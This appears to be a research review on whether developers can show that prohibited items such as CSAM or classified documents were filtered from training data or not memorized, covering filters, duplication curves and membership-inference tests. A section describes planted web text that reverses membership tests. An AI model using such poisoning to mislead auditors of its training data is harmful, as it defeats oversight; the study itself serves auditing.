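A hash list and a classifier would be a better pair, because a classifier can flag unlisted images. They still would not be fully independent, because a classifier trained on listed images will probably do best on similar images, and almost any method handles clear photographs better than blurred ones. A developer who reports such an estimate should therefore present it as a minimum and describe how each filter was built.

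An estimate of 400 missed items also does not show which images were missed or how many copies of each are in the data. The number of copies strongly affects whether a model memorizes an image.

### Near-duplicates of removed text

A filter can also fail when the developer has an exact copy of everything to be removed. Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2025) tested this with ordinary web text in *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On*. They trained language models of several sizes from scratch on 33.6 billion tokens, then gave each model the first 25 tokens of every training document and checked whether greedy decoding produced the next 25 exactly. Their main model, with 1.6 billion parameters (adjustable weights), completed 151,598 of these 50-token sequences.

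The researchers deleted the completed sequences from the data and trained new models from scratch on the rest. With exact filtering, which removed only perfect matches of all 50 tokens, the new models still completed about 40% of the deleted sequences.

They also tried approximate filters, which removed any passage that shared a shorter run of tokens with a target. The strictest removed passages that shared any run of five tokens, and about 1% of the sequences remained. But it kept only 69% of the training data, compared with about 98% for a ten-token filter and 99.95% for exact filtering. Five-token runs are often everyday phrases, so the filter removed a lot of unrelated text.

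The title of the paper suggests that models can reproduce text that they never saw. Cooper and colleagues reply that the study does not account for near-duplicates among the sequences it treats as non-members. Much of the evidence for this reply comes from Liu and colleagues' own paper. They searched the original training data for text similar to a few randomly chosen surviving sequences and found near-duplicates of every one. Several of their examples come from web templates, such as genealogy pages that repeat the same questions for different surnames. Deleting one family's page leaves hundreds of others from which a model can learn the wording.

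The search covered only a few sequences, so it does not prove that near-duplicates explain the whole 40%. The sequences that remained after the strictest filter were mostly predictable patterns, such as counting in Roman numerals, which a model can continue without having memorized anything. Liu and colleagues report no case in which a model composed a distinctive passage without similar text or a recognizable pattern to work from.

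The experiment gives no reason to doubt that an item's true absence from the training data is enough to show that the model has not memorized it, but a developer can conclude little from having deleted a file. Near-duplicates of a passage also help a model memorize it. *Mosaic Memory* (Shilov, Meeus and de Montjoye, 2024) found that a model memorized ten slightly altered copies of a passage almost as well as ten identical ones.

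Removing a classified report by its hash would likewise leave retyped versions and press quotations in the data, while a filter that matched short phrases would remove a lot of ordinary writing on the same subject. For images, a perceptual hash is the equivalent of the approximate filter, and setting its threshold involves the same trade-off. LAION's cleaning by exact hash corresponds to the weaker filter in the experiment, although LAION also removed about 65 million other entries that its safety filters had flagged as suspicious.

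### Filtering a whole concept

A developer can avoid depending on lists by removing a much broader category of images. Every CSAM image depicts a child, so a filter that removed all images of children would also remove CSAM, including images that no hotline has seen. Child-safety organizations advise developers to remove images of children from datasets that also contain adult sexual content, and many large AI companies have pledged to follow their recommendations.

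*Evaluating Concept Filtering Defenses against Child Sexual Abuse Material Generation* (Creţu, Kireev and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 20 automatic methods for detecting children in captioned images. The best method on one test set found 93.9% of the images of children, but it also flagged 35% of the images without children. At that detection rate, millions of pictures of children would remain in a dataset of billions. The best method on a second test set found 92.4%, but running it on the full dataset of 34 million images would have taken an estimated 11,920 days. The researchers instead used a faster method that found 87.3%, and they estimate that it left about 519,000 images of children in the dataset.

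These rates come from ordinary pictures, and nobody has shown that they hold for CSAM. If they do, a broad filter would catch most unlisted images, which a hash list cannot do. The filter would still leave several percent of them in the data, so it could reduce the number of prohibited items but not show that none remain.

However, the main purpose of removing a whole concept is to stop the model from producing new material. Removing CSAM alone would not achieve this, because a model can combine what it learns from harmless pictures of children and sexual pictures of adults, much as Kale and colleagues' models combined blond hair with eyeglasses.

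Creţu and colleagues used a child wearing glasses as their proxy concept. They trained image generators from scratch on filtered and unfiltered versions of two datasets, and human raters judged whether the generated images showed a child wearing glasses. Filtering made such images harder to produce, but models trained on filtered data still produced one with high probability within 12 attempts. The children in those images looked at least six years older than those from the unfiltered models. Filtering also had side effects, such as making the models less likely to generate a playground when prompted for one.

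The figure of 12 attempts may not apply to CSAM, because glasses may be easier or harder to combine with a child than the prohibited content is. A much cleaner dataset might also give better protection, since Kale and colleagues found that their models combined two features effectively only once the training data contained enough examples of them. But a filter that misses a fixed share of prohibited images leaves more of them in a larger dataset, and Creţu and colleagues expect models trained on larger datasets to produce the combination more easily.

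Removing a still broader category can work. Creţu and colleagues cite an earlier project that removed all images of people from the training data, and its researchers could not get the resulting model to draw a person. That model was far less useful than any commercial image generator. Filtering offered no protection for models with published weights, because users can train such a model further on their own images. In the experiments, this further training restored the missing concept even when the original training data had contained no children.

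## How does memorization depend on how often an item was seen?

Whether a model memorizes a prohibited item that got past the filters depends heavily on the item's *duplicate count*, the number of times the model saw it or a near-duplicate in training. Researchers have measured how memorization rises with this count, first in data that already contained repeated text and later by planting a chosen number of copies. The results give a memorization rate for each count, which a developer can in principle apply to items that nobody is allowed to test.

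### The first measurements

Two studies from 2022 established the basic pattern. One, *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models* (Carlini, Lee and colleagues, 2022), tested GPT-Neo, a family of four language models with 125 million to 6 billion parameters, trained on a public text collection called the Pile. The researchers grouped sequences from the Pile by their number of exact copies, from 2 to about 900, and drew 1,000 sequences from each group. They repeated this for lengths from 50 to 500 tokens, which gave roughly 500,000 sequences. They then gave the model all but the last 50 tokens of each sequence and checked whether greedy decoding produced those 50 exactly.

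The share of sequences that the models completed grew with the logarithm of the duplicate count, so going from 10 copies to 20 added about as many percentage points as going from 100 to 200. Model size had a similar effect, with a tenfold increase adding 19 points. The share also rose with prompt length. The largest model completed 33% of the sequences when given 50 tokens and 65% when given 450.

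These percentages are high because Carlini and colleagues deliberately chose a sample with far more repeated text than the Pile as a whole. They estimated that the largest model could reproduce at least 1% of the entire Pile. They also ran the same prompts through GPT-2, which had been trained on different data. GPT-2 completed about 6% of the sequences, compared with 40% for a GPT-Neo model of similar size, so the text's predictability explains only a small part of the result.

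The grouped sample included only sequences with at least two copies, so it did not directly measure memorization of text that appears once. Carlini and colleagues tentatively concluded that models of this size rarely memorize such text. The largest model did complete some infrequent sequences, but these tended to be easy to predict.

Kandpal, Wallace and Raffel (2022), in *Deduplicating Training Data Mitigates Privacy Risks in Language Models*, generated large amounts of text from models with up to 1.5 billion parameters, without prompting them with training data, and counted how often each 100-character training sequence appeared in it. A sequence with ten copies in the training data appeared about 1,000 times as often as a sequence with one, so over this range the rate grew roughly as the cube of the count rather than in proportion to it.

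The two curves have different shapes because the studies measured different things. Carlini and colleagues counted the sequences a model completes when given a long opening, which tests what an attacker who already has part of the item could extract. Kandpal and colleagues measured how often a model generates a sequence unprompted, which is closer to the risk of accidental reproduction. In both studies, models were far less likely to reproduce sequences that appeared once in the training data than repeated ones.

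Carlini and colleagues then tested whether their curve held for other models, with mixed results. T5, a family of models that learns by filling in deleted words, memorized much less. A T5 model with 3 billion parameters reproduced 3.5% of sequences with 100 copies, compared with 53.6% for a GPT-Neo model of about the same size. T5's curve was also uneven. Sequences with 138 to 158 copies were easier to reproduce than sequences with 159 to 196, because many in the first group were mostly blank space. A 66-billion-parameter model from a third family, OPT, memorized a smaller share of the Pile than the smallest GPT-Neo model did. OPT's developers had removed duplicates from their data, but Carlini and colleagues could not tell whether this or some other difference in the data explained the gap.

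### Experiments with planted copies

Text that happens to repeat many times, like the blank-space sequences, is often simple, so it is hard to tell whether repetition or simplicity caused the memorization. Experimenters can separate the two effects by choosing at random which items to repeat.

Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) tested this at a fairly large scale in *Hubble*. They trained models with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters on either 100 billion or 500 billion tokens of web text. They inserted book passages, biographies, test questions and other material into this text, randomly assigning each item to appear 0, 1, 4, 16, 64 or 256 times. The items with zero copies served as matched controls. Before training, they removed documents that already contained any of the inserted material, so the counts were close to exact.

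One measure was the chance that a randomly chosen inserted item scores higher than a randomly chosen control, which would be 50% if the scores were random. For passages from little-read books in the larger model, trained on 500 billion tokens, the figure was 54% with one copy, 56% with four, 73% with 16 and over 99% with 64. It rose faster for the biographies, reaching 65% at four copies and 90% at 16.

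The 8-billion-parameter model trained on 100 billion tokens assigned detectably higher probabilities to Wikipedia passages at four copies, but its verbatim output began to differ only at 16. Even one copy can have an effect, since the models answered questions from three of the inserted test sets more accurately when those questions had appeared once in training.

The larger model memorized more than the smaller one at every count. With the same number of copies, a model trained on 500 billion tokens memorized less than one trained on 100 billion, so an item's share of the training data matters as well as its raw count. Wei and colleagues suggest diluting sensitive data in a larger corpus. This helps less with prohibited items in scraped data, because a developer who enlarges the corpus by scraping more of the web may also collect more copies of them.

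Noor, Lyu and Jiang (2026), in *Frequency-Conditioned Privacy Auditing of Fine-Tuned Language Models*, studied fine-tuning, in which a developer trains an existing model further on a smaller dataset. They inserted 800 email addresses and phone numbers at six levels of repetition. They then prompted each model with the text before an address or number and checked whether greedy decoding produced that item. The rates below are averages over three training runs.

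| Copies | LLaMA-3.2-1B | Gemma-2-2B | Gemma-3-1B | VaultGemma-1B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 0.8% | 0% | 0% |
| 2 | 0.2% | 9.1% | 0% | 0% |
| 5 | 16.4% | 46.9% | 0% | 0% |
| 10 | 64.4% | 88.1% | 1.1% | 0% |
| 20 | 94.7% | 94.0% | 7.7% | 6.3% |
| 50 | 100% | 100% | 61.7% | 45.8% |

Extraction rises steeply over some range of copies in every model, but that range varies widely between models. At ten copies, the chance of extraction is 88% for one model and zero for another. Because each repetition level used different addresses, Noor and colleagues also tested Gemma-2-2B with the same 50 items at each of five levels. Extraction rose from 0% with one copy to 36% with five and 90% with ten, which confirms that repetition was the cause.

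The curve also depends on training settings. Under a second set of settings, Gemma-3-1B reproduced 29.8% of the items that had a single copy, up from zero, although the rate varied greatly between runs. Xiong and colleagues listed the influence of training settings as an open question in 2025, and this result suggests that the influence is large. The inserted items made up about a tenth of the fine-tuning examples, whereas in the Hubble models they made up less than 0.1% of the training tokens. Rates from fine-tuning are therefore probably too high for a prohibited item in a web-scale corpus, but they would be relevant for one in a small fine-tuning set.

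The training objective also affects how memorization grows with repetition. *Memorization Dynamics of Fill-in-the-Middle Pretraining* (2026) compares ordinary left-to-right models with models that also learn to fill gaps, both trained on repeated book excerpts. Extraction from the left-to-right models grew with the logarithm of the number of repetitions and then leveled off. The gap-filling models memorized more slowly at first but overtook the left-to-right models on short passages at high repetition counts.

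### Images seen once and images seen eight times

The closest evidence for photographs comes from *From Modes to Memories*, which measures memorization in diffusion models without generating a copy. The method fixes a noise level, runs an image through the model's noise-removal step, and repeatedly feeds the output back in. The output stays close to the image if the model has memorized it and drifts away otherwise. The *critical scale* is the highest noise level at which the output stays close, so a higher value indicates stronger memorization.

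The researchers trained a model on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small pictures of animals and vehicles, and repeated 64 of the images between 2 and 800 times. The median critical scale was almost the same for images outside the training data (0.137) and training images with a single copy (0.142). For images with eight or more copies, the medians ranged from 1.04 to 1.43. In a model trained without the repeats, the same images had values between 0.12 and 0.27, so the repetition caused the increase.

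Increasing the number of copies from 8 to 800 raised the critical scale by a factor of only 1.38. For images like these, knowing whether one appeared once or several times matters more than estimating the exact number of copies.

The counts refer to copies in the dataset. Training ran for 500,000 steps on 50,000 images, so the model processed even a single-copy image at least ten times. Doubling the number of passes over the data has a smaller effect than doubling the copies of a sequence. Kandpal and colleagues found that doubling the passes roughly tripled how often a model regenerated training text, at every duplicate count. Doubling the copies of one sequence makes the model regenerate it about eight times as often, if the cube rule holds. Anyone who applies a published curve to another model therefore has to count copies as the original study did and allow for a different number of passes.

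### Near-duplicates, timing and unusual items

Shilov and colleagues found that near-duplicates raise the effective number of times a model has seen an item. They used altered copies of 100-token passages. On the scale used for the Hubble results, where 50% is a coin toss, ten identical copies gave 90% and a single copy gave 59%. Changing four tokens in each version lowered the result from 90% to 87%. Changing 32 tokens lowered it to 68%, which is still higher than for a single copy.

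Shilov and colleagues found that almost 30% of the repeated sequences in the Pile have at least one near-duplicate that differs by four tokens or fewer. Carlini and colleagues grouped sequences by exact copies, so their counts left out near-duplicates that their models had also been trained on. Their curve of memorization against number of copies therefore probably overstates the risk for an item with no near-duplicates. But a developer who counts only exact copies of a photograph could seriously understate the risk if cropped or resized versions also circulate.

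Memorization also depends on when in training the model sees an item. Wei and colleagues trained six more models that saw the inserted items during only part of the run. When all the copies came in the first quarter, the final model had not memorized them. When they came in the last quarter, it memorized more than a model that saw the same copies spread over the whole run. Later training gradually overwrites what the model learned from an item unless the item appears again.

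*Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) found the same tendency in public models with 1 billion to 12 billion parameters, which gave higher probabilities to texts from later in their training. The effect on any one text is small and noisy, but over many texts it is clear enough to identify which model another model was built from. A developer cannot move prohibited items to the start of training if it has not identified them, but it could train on loosely filtered web data first and finish with data it has checked more carefully.

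The evidence on unusual items is mixed. Arnold (2025), in *Memorization in Language Models through the Lens of Intrinsic Dimension*, scored text sequences by their structural complexity. Boilerplate such as a website's privacy notice scored low, and a description of a lakeside town scored high. GPT-Neo models reproduced complex sequences less often than simple ones when there were fewer than ten copies, but complexity made little difference at several hundred copies.

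*From Modes to Memories* reports contrary evidence for images. The researchers added pictures from four sources to a training set of 10,000 CIFAR-10 images. Some resembled the rest of the set, while others, such as colored handwritten digits, looked nothing like it. They set the threshold for the critical scale so that it wrongly flagged 5% of comparable images that the model had not seen. The test detected pictures that resembled the rest of the set when there were about eight or more copies, but it detected the digits with only one.

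The two results may differ partly because the tests differ. Arnold counted exact reproductions, which favors simple text because a model can partly predict it. The image test removed that advantage by comparing each picture with unseen pictures from the same source. In a separate check of 100,000 samples from each image model, the added pictures were reproduced only if the training data contained about eight or more copies of them, however unusual they were. Rarity therefore made a picture more likely to leave a detectable trace after one copy, but no more likely to be reproduced in ordinary sampling.

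A low duplicate count therefore gives a certifier better evidence that an item cannot be extracted than that it was not memorized. A prohibited photograph that looks unlike most of the training data could be memorized from a single copy, even if it would never appear in a random sample of the model's outputs.

### Does learning require memorizing rare examples?

There is a theoretical reason to expect some memorization of single examples. *Does Learning Require Memorization?* (Feldman, 2019) considers classifiers, which are models that assign labels to inputs, such as species names to photographs. A class like "bird" consists of many subpopulations, such as one species photographed from below. A few subpopulations are common and many are rare, a pattern known as a long tail, so some will appear exactly once in any dataset.

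Feldman argues that a learner cannot tell from such a single example whether its subpopulation is moderately rare and will appear in future inputs, or so rare that the model will never encounter it again. Memorizing the label helps with all future inputs from the subpopulation in the first case and gains nothing in the second. Moderately rare subpopulations together account for a substantial share of future inputs, so the most accurate strategy is to memorize the labels of all the single examples, including those whose labels will never help.

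In mathematical form, the result is a lower bound on the model's expected error:

error ≥ lowest possible error + τ₁ × (expected number of single examples that the model gets wrong)

Here τ₁ is the expected frequency of a subpopulation given that exactly one example of it appeared in the training data. Feldman considers 50,000 subpopulations and 50,000 training examples, where the i-th most common subpopulation has a frequency proportional to 1/i. About 17% of the examples are the only one from their subpopulation, and a learner that fails to fit them does about 7% worse than the best possible learner.

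Feldman's argument is compatible with the very low rates of reproduction for text that appears once, because it concerns memorizing labels rather than reproducing inputs. Feldman applies the counterfactual test only to the label, so the learner has to store that label, which may be a single word, but does not have to store the photograph. Reproducing a passage means getting 50 tokens right in a row, and reproducing a picture means getting nearly all of it right. A model could memorize the label of every rare example and still be unable to output any of the inputs.

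As the number of copies of a text increases, verbatim reproduction rises, but counterfactual memorization can fall. *Counterfactual Memorization in Neural Language Models* (2021) applies the counterfactual test to whole texts. Among roughly 38,000 texts with near-duplicates, it found a correlation of −0.39 between counterfactual memorization and the number of near-duplicates. Removing one of many copies changes little because the others remain in the data.

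The low rates for single copies are consistent with Feldman's theorem, which does not imply that single copies are extractable. The theorem does undermine the broader claim that a model retains nothing of an item that appeared once in its training data. The Hubble models' gains on test questions that appeared once in their training data fit the theorem, as do the detectable traces of unusual images. This matters most for classified documents, because the counterpart of a label in a language model is the next token, and a secret fact may take only a few tokens to state.

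*Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail*, a 2025 survey, notes that it is unclear whether results like this theorem apply to typical datasets. *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition*, also from 2025, extends the idea, arguing that memorizing rare examples helps a model combine rare features in new ways. If so, developers who want capable models have little incentive to eliminate this kind of memorization.

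### Estimating the number of extractable items

A developer can combine a duplication curve with an estimate of what the filters missed. Let N_k be the number of prohibited items that the model saw k times, and let q_k be the chance that an item seen k times is extractable by a stated procedure. The expected number of extractable items is then

E = Σ N_k · q_k,

where the sum runs over all values of k. The formula holds even if the items are not independent of one another, because expected values always add.

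As an example with invented numbers, suppose that 400 prohibited items remain in the training data. Of these, 380 appear once, with q₁ = 10⁻⁵, and 20 appear ten times, with q₁₀ = 10⁻². The items that appear once add 380 × 10⁻⁵ = 0.0038 to the expected number of extractable items, and the repeated items add 20 × 10⁻² = 0.2, for a total of about 0.204. The repeated items make up 5% of the collection but account for 98% of this total. The chance that at least one item is extractable is at most the total, or about 20%. If the items are independent, it is about 18.5%.

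An even smaller number of heavily repeated items can outweigh all the others. One more item with 500 copies and a 50% chance of being extractable would raise the total from 0.204 to 0.704. Such items are plausible. *Privacy Issues in Large Language Models*, a 2023 survey, reports that duplication in large web datasets follows a power law, in which most text repeats rarely and a small part repeats very often. Kandpal and colleagues found individual sequences with tens of thousands of copies.

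Because repeated items account for most of the expected number, developers can lower it by removing duplicates from the entire dataset, even without knowing which items are prohibited. If this left one copy of each item in the original example, the expected number would fall from 0.204 to 0.004. In practice the gain would be smaller, because deduplication misses near-duplicates. Kandpal and colleagues found that a model trained on deduplicated text emitted about a twentieth as much of its training data as a model trained on the original. Carlini and colleagues found that deduplication reduced memorization for sequences with up to about 100 copies in the original data, but not for sequences with more.

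The repeated items contribute most only if q₁ is very small, which is hard to establish. If q₁ were 10⁻³ instead of 10⁻⁵, the 380 single items would contribute 0.38, more than the repeated ones. If a test extracts none of n items, the true rate could still be as high as about 3/n at 95% confidence. Noor and colleagues tested 200 addresses and phone numbers that had one copy each and extracted none from three of the four models. That result is compatible with a rate of up to 1.5%, or an expected 5.7 extractable items out of 380. Showing that q₁ is no higher than 10⁻⁵ would take a test of about 300,000 single-copy items with no extractions. This is feasible for ordinary web text, since a developer has plenty of it.

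The method's main weakness is that a developer has to take q_k from ordinary data and apply it to prohibited items. The available curves come from book passages, email addresses and small pictures of animals, and they differ by large factors. Nobody has published a curve for CSAM, and in most circumstances training a model to obtain one would be a crime. A prohibited photograph may be more unusual than the images in these experiments, or have a more distinctive caption, and either could change the curve.

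The values of N_k are no easier to obtain, because an estimate of missed items gives only their total and filters do not miss copies at random. Hotlines are more likely to know of widely circulated images, so the missed items may mostly be rare. But a hash filter that lacks an image's hash will miss every identical copy of that image. Without the missed items, a developer cannot tell which effect is stronger in its own data.

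## Can membership inference show that an item was absent?

A developer who cannot tell from the data which prohibited items got past its filters could look for traces of them in the trained model. *Membership inference* is a statistical test of whether a given item was in a model's training data. Researchers first used it to study privacy leaks, and many have since proposed it as evidence in copyright disputes, to show that a developer trained on a work. To certify absence, the test would have to show that an item was not in the training data.

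### Scores and thresholds

The tester uses the model's outputs to compute a score for the item, which tends to be higher if the model was trained on it. The tester computes the same score for items known to be absent from the training data and sets a threshold that few of them exceed. If 1% of them exceed it, the estimated false-positive rate is 1%. The test flags the item as a member of the training data if its score is above the threshold.

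The simplest score uses the *loss*, which for a language model is the average of −log P over the tokens of a passage. Training lowers the loss on training passages, so a low loss suggests membership. But the loss, like the generation probability, also depends on how predictable the passage is.

One remedy is a *reference model*, a second model that did not train on the passage. The tester subtracts the target model's loss from the reference model's loss, which cancels much of the effect of predictability. This works better the more alike the two models are in other respects.

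Another score, Min-K%++, needs only the target model. At each position it calculates

z = (log P(actual token) − μ) / σ,

where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of log P over the tokens that the model could have produced there, weighted by their probabilities. If μ is −2, σ is 1 and the actual token has a log-probability of −3.5, then z is −1.5, so the token was more surprising than usual for that position. The tester averages z over the K% of tokens with the lowest values, often 20%. Shetty, Haque and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Non-Membership in LLM Training Data via Rank Correlations*, explain that training on a passage tends to raise this average.

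Researchers often summarize a score by its AUC (area under the curve), which is the probability that a random member scores higher than a random non-member. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance. The percentages for the Hubble models use this measure.

### Likelihood-ratio attacks

The strongest tests estimate how the item's score would vary between training runs, both with the item in the data and without it. In LiRA (likelihood ratio attack), the tester trains many reference models in the same way as the target, each on a random half of a pool of data. About half of these models train on the item. The tester scores the item under every model, fits one bell curve to the scores from models that trained on it and another to the rest, and calculates

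Λ = p_in(s) / p_out(s),

where s is the item's score under the target model and p_in and p_out are the heights of the two curves at s. Suppose the item's loss averages 2.8 in models that trained on it and 3.0 in models that did not, with a standard deviation of 0.1 in both groups. If the target's loss is 2.85, Λ is about 2.7, so that loss is 2.7 times as likely if the item was in the training data.

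LiRA's "in" models are trained on the item being tested, which a developer could not lawfully do with CSAM. An offline version of LiRA uses only models that did not train on the item. It estimates how unusual the score would be for an absent item, but it does not estimate how often a present item would escape detection, which a certifier needs to know.

Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025), in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, tested LiRA on language models at a much larger scale than earlier work. They trained more than 4,000 models with 10 million to 1 billion parameters on web text and used 128 reference models for most attacks. When they trained models in the usual way, with one pass over an amount of data suited to the model's size, the highest AUC was 0.699, for a model with 85 million parameters. The AUC for the billion-parameter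 model was 0.553. Using 256 reference models instead of 128 raised the AUC by only 0.2%.

Repeated passes over the training data made members easier to detect. Ten passes raised the AUC for a 140-million-parameter model from 0.573 to 0.797. But detection at very low false-positive rates did not improve correspondingly, and in some cases it got worse.

Errors also occur outside borderline cases. Of the 1,000 passages with the highest LiRA scores for one model, 287 were non-members. The final version of the paper, *Exploring the Limits of Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Large Language Models* (2025), adds that random variation in training makes many individual decisions indistinguishable from a coin flip. Training on the same data in a different order can change the test's result for a passage.

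Even the passages that LiRA identified correctly were hard to extract. Of the 713 true members in the top 1,000, the easiest to extract would have taken about 230,000 attempts for a 90% chance of success.

### What a negative result is worth

Suppose an item has a 10% chance of being a member before testing, and the test has 5% power at a false-positive rate of 1%. If the test does not flag the item, the chance that it is a member anyway is

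(0.10 × 0.95) / (0.10 × 0.95 + 0.90 × 0.99) = 0.095 / 0.986 ≈ 9.6%.

The negative result barely changes the chance that the item was in the training data. A positive result from the same test would have raised that chance to 0.005 / 0.014, or about 36%.

A positive result multiplies the odds of membership by power / false-positive rate, which is 5 here. A negative result multiplies them by (1 − power) / (1 − false-positive rate), which is 0.96. A positive result from a low-power test can still be useful evidence if the false-positive rate is even lower, but a negative result barely changes the odds. At the same false-positive rate, the test would need 91% power for a negative result to lower the probability of membership from 10% to 1%.

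A tester can raise the power by lowering the threshold, but this also produces more false alarms. If a test has an AUC of 0.70, about the best that Hayes and colleagues got under ordinary conditions, and the scores of members and non-members follow bell curves of equal width, a threshold that catches 95% of members also flags about 82% of non-members. A negative result would usefully lower the probability of membership from 10% to about 2.9%, but only 18% of absent items would get one.

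Most membership tests take absence as the *null hypothesis*, the assumption that stands unless the data contradict it. The tester calculates a p-value, the probability of a result at least as extreme as the observed one if the null hypothesis is true, and rejects that hypothesis if the p-value is below a limit such as 5%. A high p-value means only that the tester did not find enough evidence of membership.

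Shetty and colleagues show that a high p-value can be misleading as evidence that data was absent from training. They used *dataset inference*, which pools the scores of many documents to test whether a model trained on the whole collection. When they applied it to a model that had trained on five datasets, it detected two of them at the 5% limit. For a set of biomedical texts from PubMed, the p-value was higher for the model that had trained on them (0.775) than for the one that had not (0.604).

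A certifier would do better with a test whose null hypothesis is that the item was present. At a 5% significance level, the test wrongly clears at most 5% of members. If it also clears half of non-members, clearing an item with a 10% prior chance of membership lowers that chance to about 1.1%. Failing to reject the null leaves the question open, which is safer than wrongly clearing a prohibited item. However, the tester has to know what scores to expect when the item was present, and the direct way to find out is to train a model on it.

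### Matching the non-members

How much a negative result tells us depends on the test's power, and published estimates of power can be far too high. Many benchmarks treat documents from before a model's training cutoff as members and later documents as non-members. The two groups differ in topics and wording, so a test can separate them without detecting any effect of training. Hayes and colleagues note that earlier studies reported AUCs of about 0.8 on such data, while similar attacks often did barely better than guessing when both groups came from the same source.

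In *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence*, Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues (2026) removed this flaw with a randomized experiment. They repeated the final 50-billion-token stage of pretraining for OLMo 2 1B, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI. They prepared 7,814 pairs of documents, matched for source, length and difficulty, and inserted one document from each pair, chosen at random, into the training data. The institute had already released a model trained on the same data in the same order without the insertions, which gave the researchers a nearly perfect reference model.

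The main results come from 4,832 pairs of documents that the model had not seen in its earlier training. The researchers inserted one document from each pair into the training data once. Training on a document had a clear average effect. In 85.4% of pairs, the inserted document gained more in log-probability than its partner. But documents varied so much that the test could seldom identify an individual member. The reference score had an AUC of 0.767 and a power of 3.8% at a false-positive rate of 1%. Scores that used no reference model had AUCs between 0.517 and 0.566, and none exceeded 1.6% power.

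The table applies the study's figures to an item with a 10% prior chance of membership. All rows assume a false-positive rate of 1%, and all but the first use the near-perfect reference model.

| Test | Power | Chance of membership after a negative result |
|---|---|---|
| Best score without a reference model | at most 1.6% | 9.9% |
| Reference score | 3.8% | 9.7% |
| Reference score adjusted for noise in each document | 8.8% | 9.3% |
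| Adjusted score with a separate threshold for each source | 31.4% | 7.1% |
| Reference score, scientific papers seen 4 times | 41% | 6.2% |
| Reference score, scientific papers seen 8 times | 79% | 2.3% |

The last two rows are rough because each level of repetition had only about 100 pairs. They suggest that a negative result is much better evidence against an item having been seen many times than against its having been seen just once. Power also varied by document type. It was 52% for short posts from the question-and-answer site StackExchange, when they had their own threshold, and 5.5% for scientific papers.

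Pooling documents makes it much easier to detect training on a collection. Thirteen matched pairs gave 80% power at the 5% false-positive limit. With a weaker reference model, the publicly available version from before the final training stage, the same power required 87 pairs.

However, the pooled test can fail completely if the non-members come from the wrong source. Inserting many scientific papers also made *other* scientific papers more probable. Papers that the researchers never inserted gained 0.0421 in average log-probability per token, more than the additional 0.0232 that a paper gained from being inserted itself. When the researchers compared 13 of these absent papers with absent StackExchange posts, the test misidentified the papers as members more than 99.9% of the time.

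The same error could also make a tester miss documents that the model did train on. Absent StackExchange posts gained 0.0066, and inserting a document added at most 0.0264 on average for any source, so inserted posts gained at most about 0.033. Absent scientific papers gained more, 0.0421, so a tester who compared inserted posts with absent papers would probably conclude that the model had not trained on the posts. Pooling more documents would make this wrong conclusion look more certain.

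Anyone checking a prohibited photograph needs controls from sources that the training data covered to the same extent as the photograph's own source. Even other prohibited photographs would make poor controls if they didn't meet this condition.

### Near-duplicate families

If the training data contains other versions of an item, they can also change the item's score. In *Near-Duplicate Families Break Exact-Record Membership Inference*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) separated whether the exact record was in the training data from whether any near-duplicate of it was, which gives four possible cases. Standard tests compare only two of them, the case where the record was present without near-duplicates and the case where neither was present.

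The researchers collected 200 news articles with naturally occurring near-duplicates, such as syndicated versions of the same story, and fine-tuned copies of a 2.8-billion-parameter model on different combinations of these texts. They set LiRA's threshold for each article at a nominal false-positive rate of 1%, using models trained on neither the article nor its near-duplicates. When the training data contained only the near-duplicates, LiRA flagged 99.7% of the absent articles as members. After the researchers removed close duplicates and retrained, the less similar versions that remained still produced false-positive rates above 90% at a nominal rate of 5%.

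These flags are errors for a copyright owner trying to prove that one exact text was used, but most would be correct for a certifier, who also has to cover altered copies and so counts near-duplicates as members.

Correcting false flags is dangerous for a certifier because it can make the test miss items that were in the training data. When the researchers raised a threshold to reduce false flags on articles with near-duplicates from 88% to 5%, the test's power fell from 34% to zero for members without near-duplicates and from 99% to 17% for members with them. A developer who adopted a threshold designed for copyright cases could therefore have a test that almost never detects anything. The threshold would also be too high if the training data contained near-duplicates of the supposedly absent controls, because these would raise the controls' scores.

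When an image classifier's training data contained near-duplicates of an image, tests for whether the exact image was also there did barely better than chance, with an AUC of 0.52. The AUC for the language model was higher, at 0.75. A negative result for an exact image may therefore be uninformative if the training data contained altered copies, although a test for the whole family of near-duplicates could still detect that family.

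### Planted data

Developers who scrape the web train on material that other people can alter. In *What Really is a Member?*, Mangaokar, Hooda and colleagues (2025) tested whether planted text could mislead membership tests without changing whether the tested item was a member. They counted a text as a member if the training data contained something sufficiently similar, under several definitions of similarity. They then fine-tuned models with up to 12 billion parameters on data that included planted passages.

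The planted text made members look absent and non-members look present, which pushed almost every test below chance. In one experiment, the reference-model test had been the most accurate on clean data, with an AUC of 0.647. With the planted text, its AUC fell to 0.089, meaning it misranked most pairs of members and non-members. Dataset inference also reversed. In the same experiment, its p-value for a collection of real members rose from 0.007 to 0.999.

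Mangaokar and colleagues also prove that accuracy on clean data and resistance to planting are in conflict. They measure a test's advantage over guessing, summed over all thresholds, and show that

advantage on clean data + advantage on planted data ≤ δ,

where δ measures how imperfectly planted text can imitate the effect of other text on the test. If the imitation is nearly perfect, δ is close to zero, and any advantage on clean data becomes a disadvantage of about the same size on planted data. The experiments covered only fine-tuning, and planted text would make up a much smaller share of a web-scale corpus. Still, a developer who measures a test's power on clean data has not shown that it has that power on data that an adversary could influence.

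### Error rates without retraining

Even with honest data and well-chosen controls, the error rates of a membership test are hard to establish for a particular item. Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024), in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained on Your Data*, set out the difficulty. They define the false-positive rate for an item x as

FPR = Pr[the test flags x | the model trained on the data without x].

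The probability is over the randomness of training, so measuring it requires retraining the model many times without x. An outsider does not know the training data, and retraining a large model even once is very expensive. Testers therefore score other non-members under the one model they have, which measures a different quantity.

Zhang and colleagues illustrate the difference with an extreme example. Suppose a model not trained on x has a loss on x of 0 in half of all training runs and 1 in the other half, while its loss on every other non-member is always 1. A test that flags any loss below 0.5 has a false-positive rate of 50% for x, but a tester who measures the rate on the other non-members gets zero.

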